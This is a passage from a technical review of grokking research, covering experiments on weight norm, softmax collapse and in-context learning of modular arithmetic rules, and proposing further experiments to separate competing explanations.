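The failures with strong weight decay are more informative. A decay of 5.0 was too strong for the networks to memorize at all. With a decay of 2.0, the squared norm at memorization was 599, close to the 568 that networks with a decay of 0.5 reached after grokking. Yet seven of the ten runs never grokked, and the other three took over 40,000 steps. A small norm is therefore not enough for a network to generalize quickly.

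Slow shrinking of the weight norm also can't easily explain the full effect of the learning rate. The formula predicts that a rate 20 times smaller should make the delay about 20 times longer, unless the norms also change. But the mean time to grok rose about 120-fold, from 840 steps to about 100,000.

The formula also can't predict the outcome, because both norms are inputs to it. Its derivation ignores the gradient of the training loss after memorization. If that gradient were zero, weight decay would shrink the general solution too. In practice, the shrinking stops when the loss gradient balances weight decay, and in Varma and colleagues' theory the same balance determines how weight is divided between the circuits.

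### Holding the norm fixed

A falling norm might accompany grokking without causing it. To test this, Truong and colleagues controlled the norm directly in a small network without attention, which learned addition modulo 59 from 40% of the table. In ordinary runs, the norm at which the network grokked hardly varied with the amount of data or, at strong enough weight decay, with the learning rate. But it did vary with weight decay, from about 49 at a strength of 3 to 55 at 1 and 63 at 0.3, so even in ordinary training there is no single norm at which the rule appears.

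In the main experiment, they let the network memorize and then rescaled all its weights after every step to hold the total norm at a chosen value. They ran 16 seeds at each value:

| Norm | Relative to ordinary grokking | Median step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every norm, although a few at the highest value had not done so when the runs ended at 30,000 steps. In longer runs, all of them did. If $\rho$ is the norm relative to its ordinary value, the time to grok is roughly

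$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto e^{7.5\rho}$$

so a norm 10% larger about doubles the time. The growth slows above a $\rho$ of about 1.25. The same exponent fitted four moduli between 41 and 71. The learning rate mattered less, since an eightfold increase shortened the time by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.2.

Two controls support a causal reading. Rescaling the network to its ordinary norm at every step caused no delay, so rescaling does not by itself delay grokking. Rescaling it once and then training freely changed the time to grok by no more than about 15%, because the norm soon drifted back, so a change in norm must be sustained to alter the timing of the switch substantially.

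Truong and colleagues also argue that the delay at high norms is more than an effect of weak regularization, because no weight decay setting reaches those norms. But they compared only decay strengths of 1 and above, and their own runs with a decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of 63, the norm in the third row of the table. The experiment establishes that norm affects timing, but weak decay and a high fixed norm may delay grokking in the same way.

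They do not derive the exponential from theory. One plausible cause is that larger weights produce larger logits. Once a network has memorized its data, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the logit margin, so a larger norm would leave less gradient to build the general circuit.

The effect also depends on whether the model uses layer normalization, which rescales its internal activations to a standard size. In a one-layer attention model without it, a 15% increase in norm made grokking about eleven times slower. With it, holding one group of weights at a higher norm delayed grokking at most about twofold. Enlarging the weights before a normalization layer has little effect on the output, so their norm no longer controls the size of the logits. Most transformers use layer normalization, including the GPT-2 design behind the linear regression experiments,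 so the delay formula may not apply to transient in-context learning.

The networks in this experiment still switch to the rule, even though rescaling cancels the overall shrinkage from weight decay. Circuit efficiency can explain this, because the circuits must still share a fixed total norm. In the earlier example with two lookup tables, a squared norm of 80 gives a total logit of 10 when the network divides the weight 8 to 2 in favour of the general table. If the network only memorizes, the same norm gives a logit of about 4.5. Moving weight to the more efficient circuit therefore lowers the training loss even when the total norm stays the same.

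### Different delays at the same norm

If norm alone set the timing, networks with the same norm would grok at the same time. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, report a counterexample. They trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97 and measured how evenly the final internal vectors vary across their $d$ possible directions:

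$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k\log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the variance along direction $k$. This normalized entropy is 1 if the vectors vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary in only one. In ordinary runs it fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 by the time the networks grokked, as the vectors became concentrated on a few sine and cosine patterns.

To oppose this concentration, the team blended 10% of another example's vector into each example's vector during training. Mean grokking time rose from 14,360 to 19,420 steps. When they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the ordinary runs, 28 of 30 runs grokked, and those took 22,664 steps on average, so something other than norm was delaying grokking.

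The delay need not come from entropy, because blending examples also changes the gradients and makes the training problem harder. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects could explain part of the delay. Low entropy was also not sufficient for generalization. One of their networks without attention reached an entropy of 0.15 but had not generalized after 80,000 steps.

The ordinary runs in this study are also a problem for the delay formula. With 20% of the table and a weight decay of 1, the norm rose, levelled off and stayed high when the networks grokked. With half of the table and the same decay, the squared norm of similar networks in the delay-law study had fallen about tenfold. Truong and colleagues prove that under their assumptions a delay requires a fall in norm, so those assumptions must fail in at least some ordinary grokking runs.

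Earlier work supports this. Truong and colleagues report that Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo found that a sparse part of a grokked network generalizes faster than a full network with the same norm. The speed of generalization evidently depends on which weights the network uses as well as how large they are.

### Grokking while the norm rises

Networks can grok without weight decay if rounding errors don't stop them. Prieto and colleagues call these errors softmax collapse. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves the 1 unchanged. Once the correct logit exceeds the others by roughly 16 to 20 on this task, rounding removes the wrong answers' terms from the softmax's sum of exponentials. The computed loss then becomes exactly zero, and so does the gradient for the correct answer.

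With enough data, their networks began to generalize without weight decay, then stopped improving when these errors set in. Using 64-bit arithmetic postponed the errors and let test accuracy rise further. With less data, the errors began before test accuracy had improved at all. This suggests that weight decay sometimes helps simply by keeping the logits small enough for training to continue.

To avoid the errors, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

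$$s(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & x\ge 0\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & x<0\end{cases}$$

With this function, called StableMax, networks trained on 40% of the modular addition table grokked without regularization, while their weight norm rose substantially.

This result rules out the claim that the norm must fall for a network to grok. It doesn't show that the general rule needs more weight than memorization, because StableMax also requires much larger logits to reach the same probability. Suppose there are 113 answers, the correct one has a logit of $z$ and every other has $-z$. For the correct answer to have a probability of 99%, $z$ must be about 4.7 with the ordinary softmax and about 104 with StableMax. Under Varma and colleagues' toy model, a three-layer network would need weights almost three times as large to produce the larger logit. Efficiency compares circuits at the same logit, so the total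 norm can rise while the network moves to a more efficient circuit.

Prieto and colleagues also tested whether scaling up the logits causes the delay. When they removed the part of each gradient that only scales the logits up, the networks generalized without the long period of overfitting. They therefore explain the timing by what the updates do after memorization. Weight decay can also shorten the delay, by counteracting the scaling.

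In *When Data Falls Short*, the study of grokking with a teacher network, Singh and colleagues make the stronger claim that their networks' rising weight norm disproves that grokking needs a lower one. But among networks trained on 30% of the table without a teacher, those with weight decay had grokked after 15,000 steps, while those with plain Adam had not.

The teacher may have supplied information that made the general rule easier to find, so these runs are weak evidence about what leads a network to use that rule in ordinary grokking. Singh and colleagues also used StableMax and compared the final norm with the norm at the start of training. A test of efficiency would compare the final norm with that of a memorizing network that produces equally large logits.

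According to Truong and colleagues, *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) demonstrates grokking with regularization that favours sparse or low-rank solutions instead of a small Euclidean norm. That norm often grows as these networks generalize. Adding depth can also produce grokking without explicit regularization.

This suggests that weight norm is only one possible measure of how much a solution is penalized. In the earlier example, weight decay penalizes four weights of 0.5 and 10,000 weights of 0.01 equally, but a penalty on the sum of absolute weights is 2 for the first set and 100 for the second. If a general rule uses few weights, such a penalty could favour it even when its norm is no smaller than that of the memorized answers. The efficiency view could accommodate this by measuring each circuit with whatever penalty is in use,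 but weight norm would then have no special role in the explanation.

### Losing the rule without weight decay

Without weight decay, a network can also lose its ability to generalize after grokking, as in Prakash and Martin's MNIST experiment. This reverses grokking more closely than ungrokking does, because the training data did not change. A small weight decay largely prevented the drop in generalization.

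As with the L2 penalty on the Omniglot task, the pressure on the weights seems to affect which solution remains as well as when the network switches. The collapse is also puzzling for the same reason as the Omniglot baseline, because the implicit bias of training without decay should preserve an efficient general rule.

Total norm may be the wrong quantity here as well. Weight decay would restrain the few extremely large weights that Prakash and Martin found, even if it had little effect on the rest of the network. The network's unusually large starting weights may also have made the collapse more likely.

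The modular-addition experiments with weight decay show no such reversal, but they are much shorter. In Truong and colleagues' entropy study, the normalized entropy kept falling slowly after grokking in all ten ordinary runs. They suggest that a later rise might signal the start of a collapse, but their runs were too short to test this. They lasted at most 50,000 steps, and the MNIST run was 200 times as long.

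### Timing and outcome

There is good evidence that weight norm affects the timing of grokking in small networks without layer normalization. Holding the norm at a different value speeds up or delays grokking, and the delay is roughly inversely proportional to weight decay over a tenfold range. But norm alone doesn't determine the timing, since blending the internal vectors delays grokking at a matched norm, and removing the scaling part of the gradient speeds it up.

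The evidence that total norm determines the outcome is much weaker. On addition modulo 59, the networks ended with the same kind of solution across the range of fixed norms. The main exception was on addition modulo 31, where networks held at 85% of their ordinary norm memorized the training data but did not grok within the run. Their weights may have been too small to form the general circuit, which would be a limit on what the network can represent rather than a preference for low norms.

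Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments give better evidence about whether a network ends up memorizing or using the rule, and they support relative efficiency as the deciding factor. Norm experiments that start from a memorizing network and always use enough data can't test this, because the network is expected to end up using the rule in every run.

A stronger test would hold the norm of a grokked network fixed and then reduce its training data. If relative efficiency determines the outcome, the network should still return to memorization at about the same dataset size, whatever its norm. If the switch requires a falling norm or active weight decay, the network should keep generalizing.

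The same method could test the explanations of transient in-context learning. Researchers could let an Omniglot network learn to copy, then hold its norm at different values without adding a penalty. If copying always needs a smaller norm than the strategy that replaces it, in-context learning should last at every norm large enough to support copying. If copying is efficient only while the logits are moderate, in-context learning should last at low norms and fade at high ones. In a network with layer normalization, researchers would need to control the weights that set the size of the logits, because the total norm could change without affecting the output.

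## Modular arithmetic: both transitions in one family of tasks

Most experiments on grokking are hard to compare with those on transient in-context learning because they use different tasks and different amounts of weight decay. *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) combined the two settings by training transformers on many modular-arithmetic rules at once. The networks had to infer from examples which rule applied. A network can therefore memorize or generalize over the numbers it receives and, separately, over the rules.

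### Inferring a hidden rule

Each task is a rule of the form

$$z = ax + by \pmod{29}$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ stay the same throughout a sequence, but the network never sees them. It reads up to 32 triples of $x$, $y$ and $z$ and must predict each $z$ from the triples before it. There are $29^2 = 841$ possible tasks and 841 possible input pairs.

Suppose the input (1, 2) gives 18 and (3, 1) gives 24. Then

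$$a + 2b = 18, \qquad 3a + b = 24 \pmod{29}$$

Tripling the first equation and subtracting the second gives $5b = 30$, so $b = 6$ and $a = 6$. For the next input, (4, 3), the rule gives 24 + 18 = 42, which leaves a remainder of 13.

One example does not determine the rule, because 29 rules turn (1, 2) into 18, one for each value of $b$, and each gives a different answer for (3, 1). Two examples determine it unless one input is a multiple of the other.

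A network could calculate the answer from the examples, which works for any rule, or it could store the rules from training and check which one fits the examples. Both methods use the context, as both predictors do in linear regression.

### Two kinds of held-out data

He and colleagues held out some of the input pairs and some of the tasks. They then tested each network on trained tasks with new inputs, on new tasks with trained inputs, and on sequences where both were new. Counting 75% accuracy as success, they found four phases, all with good performance on the training data:

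| Phase | Trained tasks, new inputs | New tasks, trained inputs | New tasks, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorization | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| In-distribution generalization | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Out-of-distribution memorization | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Out-of-distribution generalization | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

In six-layer networks, training on a larger share of the input pairs improved accuracy on new inputs. Training on more tasks led to success on new tasks, starting at 256 training tasks, about 30% of the total.

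He et al. compare the change over inputs with grokking because the amount of data drives both. However, they don't show the delay that defines grokking, because their main training curves cover training sequences and sequences with both a new task and new inputs, but not trained tasks with new inputs.

The networks were also hard to train. With ordinary random batches, the loss usually stalled near 3.0, not far below the 3.4 expected from guessing at random among 29 answers. He et al. solved this by giving every task an equal share of each batch and using the same inputs for all tasks. They also chose the training tasks in groups of four that shared coefficients, such as (2, 5), (2, 8), (7, 5) and (7, 8), so that a network could build on a coefficient it had already learned.

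### Success on new tasks rises and falls

With 256 training tasks and 60% of the input pairs, the six-layer network's accuracy on new tasks with new inputs rose and then fell. With 512 tasks, about 61% of the total, that accuracy did not fall before training ended at 200,000 steps. These curves are averages over three seeds, but each measurement used only 16 sequences.

The phases don't show this loss because He and colleagues used early stopping, which saves the network before its performance declines. They also took the best of three seeds. The phase boundary at 256 tasks therefore marks where a network can succeed on new tasks at some point in training. The number of tasks needed for it to keep succeeding is between 256 and 512. Gibson and colleagues found a similar pair of thresholds for Markov chains.

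Depth mattered too. Two-layer networks with 256 tasks failed on new tasks at the end of training. With more tasks, they went straight from memorizing to succeeding on new tasks, but their training accuracy fell sharply. Four-layer networks with 256 tasks kept some ability on new tasks. The main text reports no transience at this depth, but training curves in the appendix show that it can occur. The transience disappeared with more tasks or more input pairs.

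Most of these networks used AdamW with a weight decay of 2.0 and a peak learning rate of 0.00015. At that rate, the decay shrinks every weight by 0.03% per step, so a weight with no other updates would halve in about 2,300 steps. Training was therefore long enough for weight decay to matter, yet the six-layer network still lost its ability on new tasks.

This loss counts against the simple claim that weight decay protects general solutions. But He and colleagues report no comparison without weight decay, so the decay could have slowed the loss, sped it up or made no difference. A decay of 2.0 might have been too strong, just as the largest L2 penalties seemed to be on Omniglot. They tried strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 to choose their settings, but only on two-layer networks, and they don't report the results for each value.

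### How the networks find the answer

He and colleagues identified two methods in networks that succeeded on new tasks. In ratio matching, the network uses an earlier input that is a multiple of the current one. Since (2, 4) is twice (1, 2), the answer is twice 18, or 36, which leaves a remainder of 7. In modular regression, the network combines several examples. The input (4, 3) is the sum of (1, 2) and (3, 1), so the answer is 18 plus 24, or 42, which leaves a remainder of 13. The network can do this without calculating $a$ and $b$ explicitly.

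Both two-layer and four-layer networks used ratio matching when they had few examples. With about ten examples, the four-layer networks switched to modular regression and became almost perfect on new tasks, while the two-layer networks mostly kept matching ratios. Nonzero inputs fall into 30 groups of multiples, so a network with 31 random examples would find a match for only about 65% of queries. This helps explain why the two-layer networks did worse.

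Inside the networks, the numbers form circles, as they do in Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition. Here a number's position on the circle depends on its logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. The logarithms use base 27 because the powers of 27 cover all 28 nonzero numbers modulo 29. For example, the logarithms of 2 and 3 are 15 and 19. These add up to 34, which equals 6 modulo 28, and the logarithm of the product, 2 × 3 = 6, is also 6.

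In the two-layer network, one first-layer head attends mostly within the current triple. Its output arranges the pairs $(x, y)$ in a circle of circles, with $x$ determining the position on the large circle. A second-layer head compares the current pair with earlier ones, as ratio matching requires. In networks trained on fewer tasks, which failed on new ones, the attention patterns were patchy and the pairs no longer formed clear circles.

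The circles are good evidence that networks that succeed on new tasks represent numbers differently. He and colleagues compared separate networks trained on different numbers of tasks, but did not track the representations in the six-layer network as its performance on new tasks rose and then fell. It is therefore unclear whether its general circuit disappeared or remained while a memorizing circuit determined the output.

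### A critical number of tasks?

If circuit efficiency explains these transitions, the boundary between 256 and 512 tasks would be a critical dataset size, measured in number of tasks. With fewer tasks than this, weight decay should help replace the general method with stored rules, as it should on Omniglot with few classes.

The six-layer results fit this prediction. As with ungrokking, slow learning can't explain the loss, because the network had already learned the general method.

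However, Varma et al.'s theory assumes that both solutions fit the training data equally well, which doesn't seem to hold here. He et al. found that networks did worse on the training sequences when they succeeded on new tasks, so the general method apparently fit the training data less well than memorizing did.

Even ideal versions of the two solutions differ in fit, because a network that knows the list of training tasks can rule out most other rules after a single example. The loss on the next answer is then about the logarithm of the number of rules left:

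| Training tasks | Training tasks that fit one example | Loss from memorizing | Loss from the general method | Advantage of memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | about 9.5 | 2.25 | 3.37 | 1.12 |
| 512 | about 18 | 2.89 | 3.37 | 0.48 |
| 841 | 29 | 3.37 | 3.37 | 0 |

After two examples, both methods have usually identified the rule exactly, so nearly all of the advantage comes from the second answer. Averaged over the 32 answers in a sequence, the advantage is about 0.035 with 256 tasks and 0.015 with 512. Both are small, but small differences in loss seem to determine the outcome on Omniglot too.

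The measured losses suggest that real networks use this advantage. At the end of training, the six-layer network with 256 tasks had an unusually high loss on new tasks after one example, as we would expect if it used only its stored rules. About 8.5 of those rules fit the example, but on most inputs none of them gives the right answer for a new task. With 512 tasks, the loss did not surge at any depth, so those networks showed no sign of relying on a stored list.

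The learning-order view can therefore explain the boundary too. Suppose that doubling the number of tasks doubles the complexity penalty in the formula from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, and that the exponent $a$ is 0.5. Given the advantages in the table, memorization would then need about 20 times as many steps to take over. A network that switched at 100,000 steps with 256 tasks would switch at around two million with 512, long after He and colleagues stopped training.

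In a four-layer run with 256 tasks, the network learned six tasks almost instantly and the others later. The general method may therefore appear after the network has memorized a few tasks but before it has memorized all of them, rather than before any memorization.

The number of repetitions is another possible explanation. Every batch had 1,024 sequences, so each task appeared four times per batch with 256 tasks and twice with 512. Over the whole run, the network with 512 tasks saw 400,000 sequences per task, compared with 800,000 for the network with 256, and it also had more rules to store.

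Changing the modulus doesn't separate the accounts either. He et al. found that when the modulus was raised from 29 to 37 and 47, networks needed more training tasks to succeed on new ones. On the efficiency view, the general circuit may need more weight for a larger modulus. But the same 256 tasks also make up a smaller share of the possible rules, which makes memorizing them more useful. After one example, the advantage of memorizing would be about 2.0 with a modulus of 47, compared with 1.12 with a modulus of 29.

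### Capacity and the speed of memorization

He and colleagues suggest that networks switch to the general method when they can no longer store all the tasks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* offers a way to check this, because it estimates that small transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, He and colleagues' two-layer networks, which had about 6.3 million parameters, could store nearly 5 million bits. A table of the answers to 60% of the inputs in each of 512 tasks needs only about 1.3 million bits.

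This estimate is rough because it extends a figure from much smaller networks. Depth might also limit how well a network can find the right stored rule, even if it has room for every rule. Still, a lack of storage seems unlikely to explain the boundary, especially in the six-layer networks, which had three times as many parameters.

The speed of memorization may matter more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tested its role in grokking by varying the width of two-layer transformers trained on half of the table for modular division. It measured how many epochs a network took to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out half ($T_{\text{gen}}$) and how many it took to fit 99% of the comparable random data ($T_{\text{mem}}$).

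The time to memorize depended mainly on the fraction $f$ of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12\,e^{11.1f}$$

By this formula, memorizing takes about 37 epochs when the data would fill 10% of the network's capacity and 111 epochs at 20%. Larger networks therefore memorize the same data faster. They also generalize faster, but among small networks, memorization speeds up more steeply with size than generalization does. Small networks generalized first, while larger ones memorized first and then grokked.

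Across ten prime moduli between 97 and 139, the size at which the two times were equal predicted the size at which all ten seeds began to show a delay, with a rank correlation of 0.99. However, the predicted size was typically about 48% too large. $T_{\text{gen}}$ is also an imperfect measure of generalization alone, because the network may be memorizing at the same time.

A larger modulus gives the network more data to memorize. Extrapolating from the ten primes, the study predicts that no network size should consistently grok above a prime of about 168, because generalization would always be faster than memorization. The prediction held at 193, 197 and 199, where none of the tested sizes showed a delay in every seed, but there were five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191.

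This critical prime is different from the critical dataset size. It concerns which solution the network learns first, not which one it ends with.

The speed results also suggest why transience was clearest in He and colleagues' deepest networks. If larger networks store tasks faster, they are more likely to replace the general method before training ends. But the timescale study can't confirm this for depth, because it located both the onset of grokking and the crossing of the two times in only two of its depth comparisons.

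Its weight decay results are limited as well. The study tried strengths from 0 to 3 on six primes but could locate both points in only 19 of 42 combinations. In those, the predicted size was typically about 2.7 times too large, and it predicted the actual size no better than the prime and decay strength alone. Consistent grokking occurred without weight decay for at least two of the primes.

### Later experiments on in-context modular tasks

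Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained six-layer transformers on the same mod-29 tasks, using between 32 and 512 tasks and four seeds for each setting. Networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks reached high accuracy on new tasks with inputs seen in training, whatever share of the inputs they trained on. They succeeded on new tasks with new inputs only at the highest task counts, and this also depended on the share of inputs used in training.

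These results support He and colleagues' finding that the number of tasks matters for generalizing to new ones, but they don't test transience. Qchohi and Rossi report how accuracy varies with the number of tasks and don't report a rise and fall during training. They trained with 256 tasks for 100,000 steps, half as long as He and colleagues, and with an AdamW weight decay of 1 instead of 2. If the networks kept their ability on new tasks, either difference could explain why.

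Some runs used a second optimizer, IVON, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight. These runs had a weight decay of at most 0.00001 and still reached high accuracy on new tasks with inputs seen in training. Strong weight decay therefore seems unnecessary for learning new tasks from examples. When the inputs were also new, IVON did worse than AdamW unless training covered most of the input pairs. But the optimizers differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in accuracy to weight decay.

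Qchohi and Rossi were mainly interested in epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much a network's predictions vary across plausible settings of its weights:

$$\text{EU} = H\!\left[\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p_s\right]-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}H[p_s]$$

Here $p_s$ is the prediction from the $s$-th sampled set of weights, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If two samples each put all their probability on a different answer, the uncertainty is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The uncertainty is zero if both split their probability evenly between the same two answers, because their predictions are identical.

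This uncertainty peaked and then fell sharply before accuracy on held-out data became high. To explain the timing, Qchohi and Rossi analysed a linear regression with $d$ parameters and $n$ examples. Test error falls later than training error by approximately

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\log\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{\lambda}}}{\frac{n}{\sigma^2}(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2+\frac{1}{\tau^2}}$$

where $\lambda = d/n$, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $1/\tau^2$ acts as an L2 penalty. Take $n/\sigma^2 = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.81$, a penalty of 0.01 halves the delay from 230 to 115. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the same penalty only reduces it from 2.8 to 2.7. Regularization therefore matters most when data are scarce relative to the number of parameters.

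The linear model produces delayed generalization without separate memorizing and generalizing circuits. But it assumes that training ends at the correct solution, so it can't explain why a network would later lose a general method. The uncertainty measure might still give early warning of transience if uncertainty on new tasks rises before accuracy falls, but Qchohi and Rossi don't report testing this.

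*Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a harder rule, $b^{a^x} \bmod P$, and tests transformers on unseen combinations of $a$ and $b$. It compares contexts that include a simpler subtask with contexts that contain only the full task. This comparison doesn't address how many tasks a network needs to keep a general method.

### Runs that could separate the explanations

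He and colleagues' experiment shows that a network can lose a general method under strong weight decay and that having more tasks at least delays the loss. It can't separate the amount of weight that memorizing needs from how well it fits the data or how soon the network learns it, because all three can change with the number of tasks. Three additional experiments would help:

| Experiment | If the weight each solution needs decides | If fit and learning order decide |
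|---|---|---|
| Train on 512 tasks for several million steps | Success on new tasks lasts | Success on new tasks may eventually fade |
| Vary weight decay, including zero, with 256 to 512 tasks | The boundary is the same at every strength above zero | Stronger decay moves the boundary to fewer tasks |
| Leave the first two answers in each sequence out of the loss | The boundary barely moves | Success on new tasks lasts with fewer training tasks |

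The third experiment tests fit most directly because it would remove nearly all of the ideal memorizing solution's advantage while keeping 30 of the 32 answers, the same tasks and the same weight decay. It resembles the Omniglot experiment with identical drawings, which also removed a disadvantage of the general solution. All these runs should give each task the same number of training sequences, so that differences in the amount of training don't affect the result.

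Researchers could also look for the circle patterns in the six-layer network before and after its accuracy on new tasks falls. If the circles remain, the general circuit may still be there but have too little influence on the answer. If they break up, the network has probably lost part of the general circuit.
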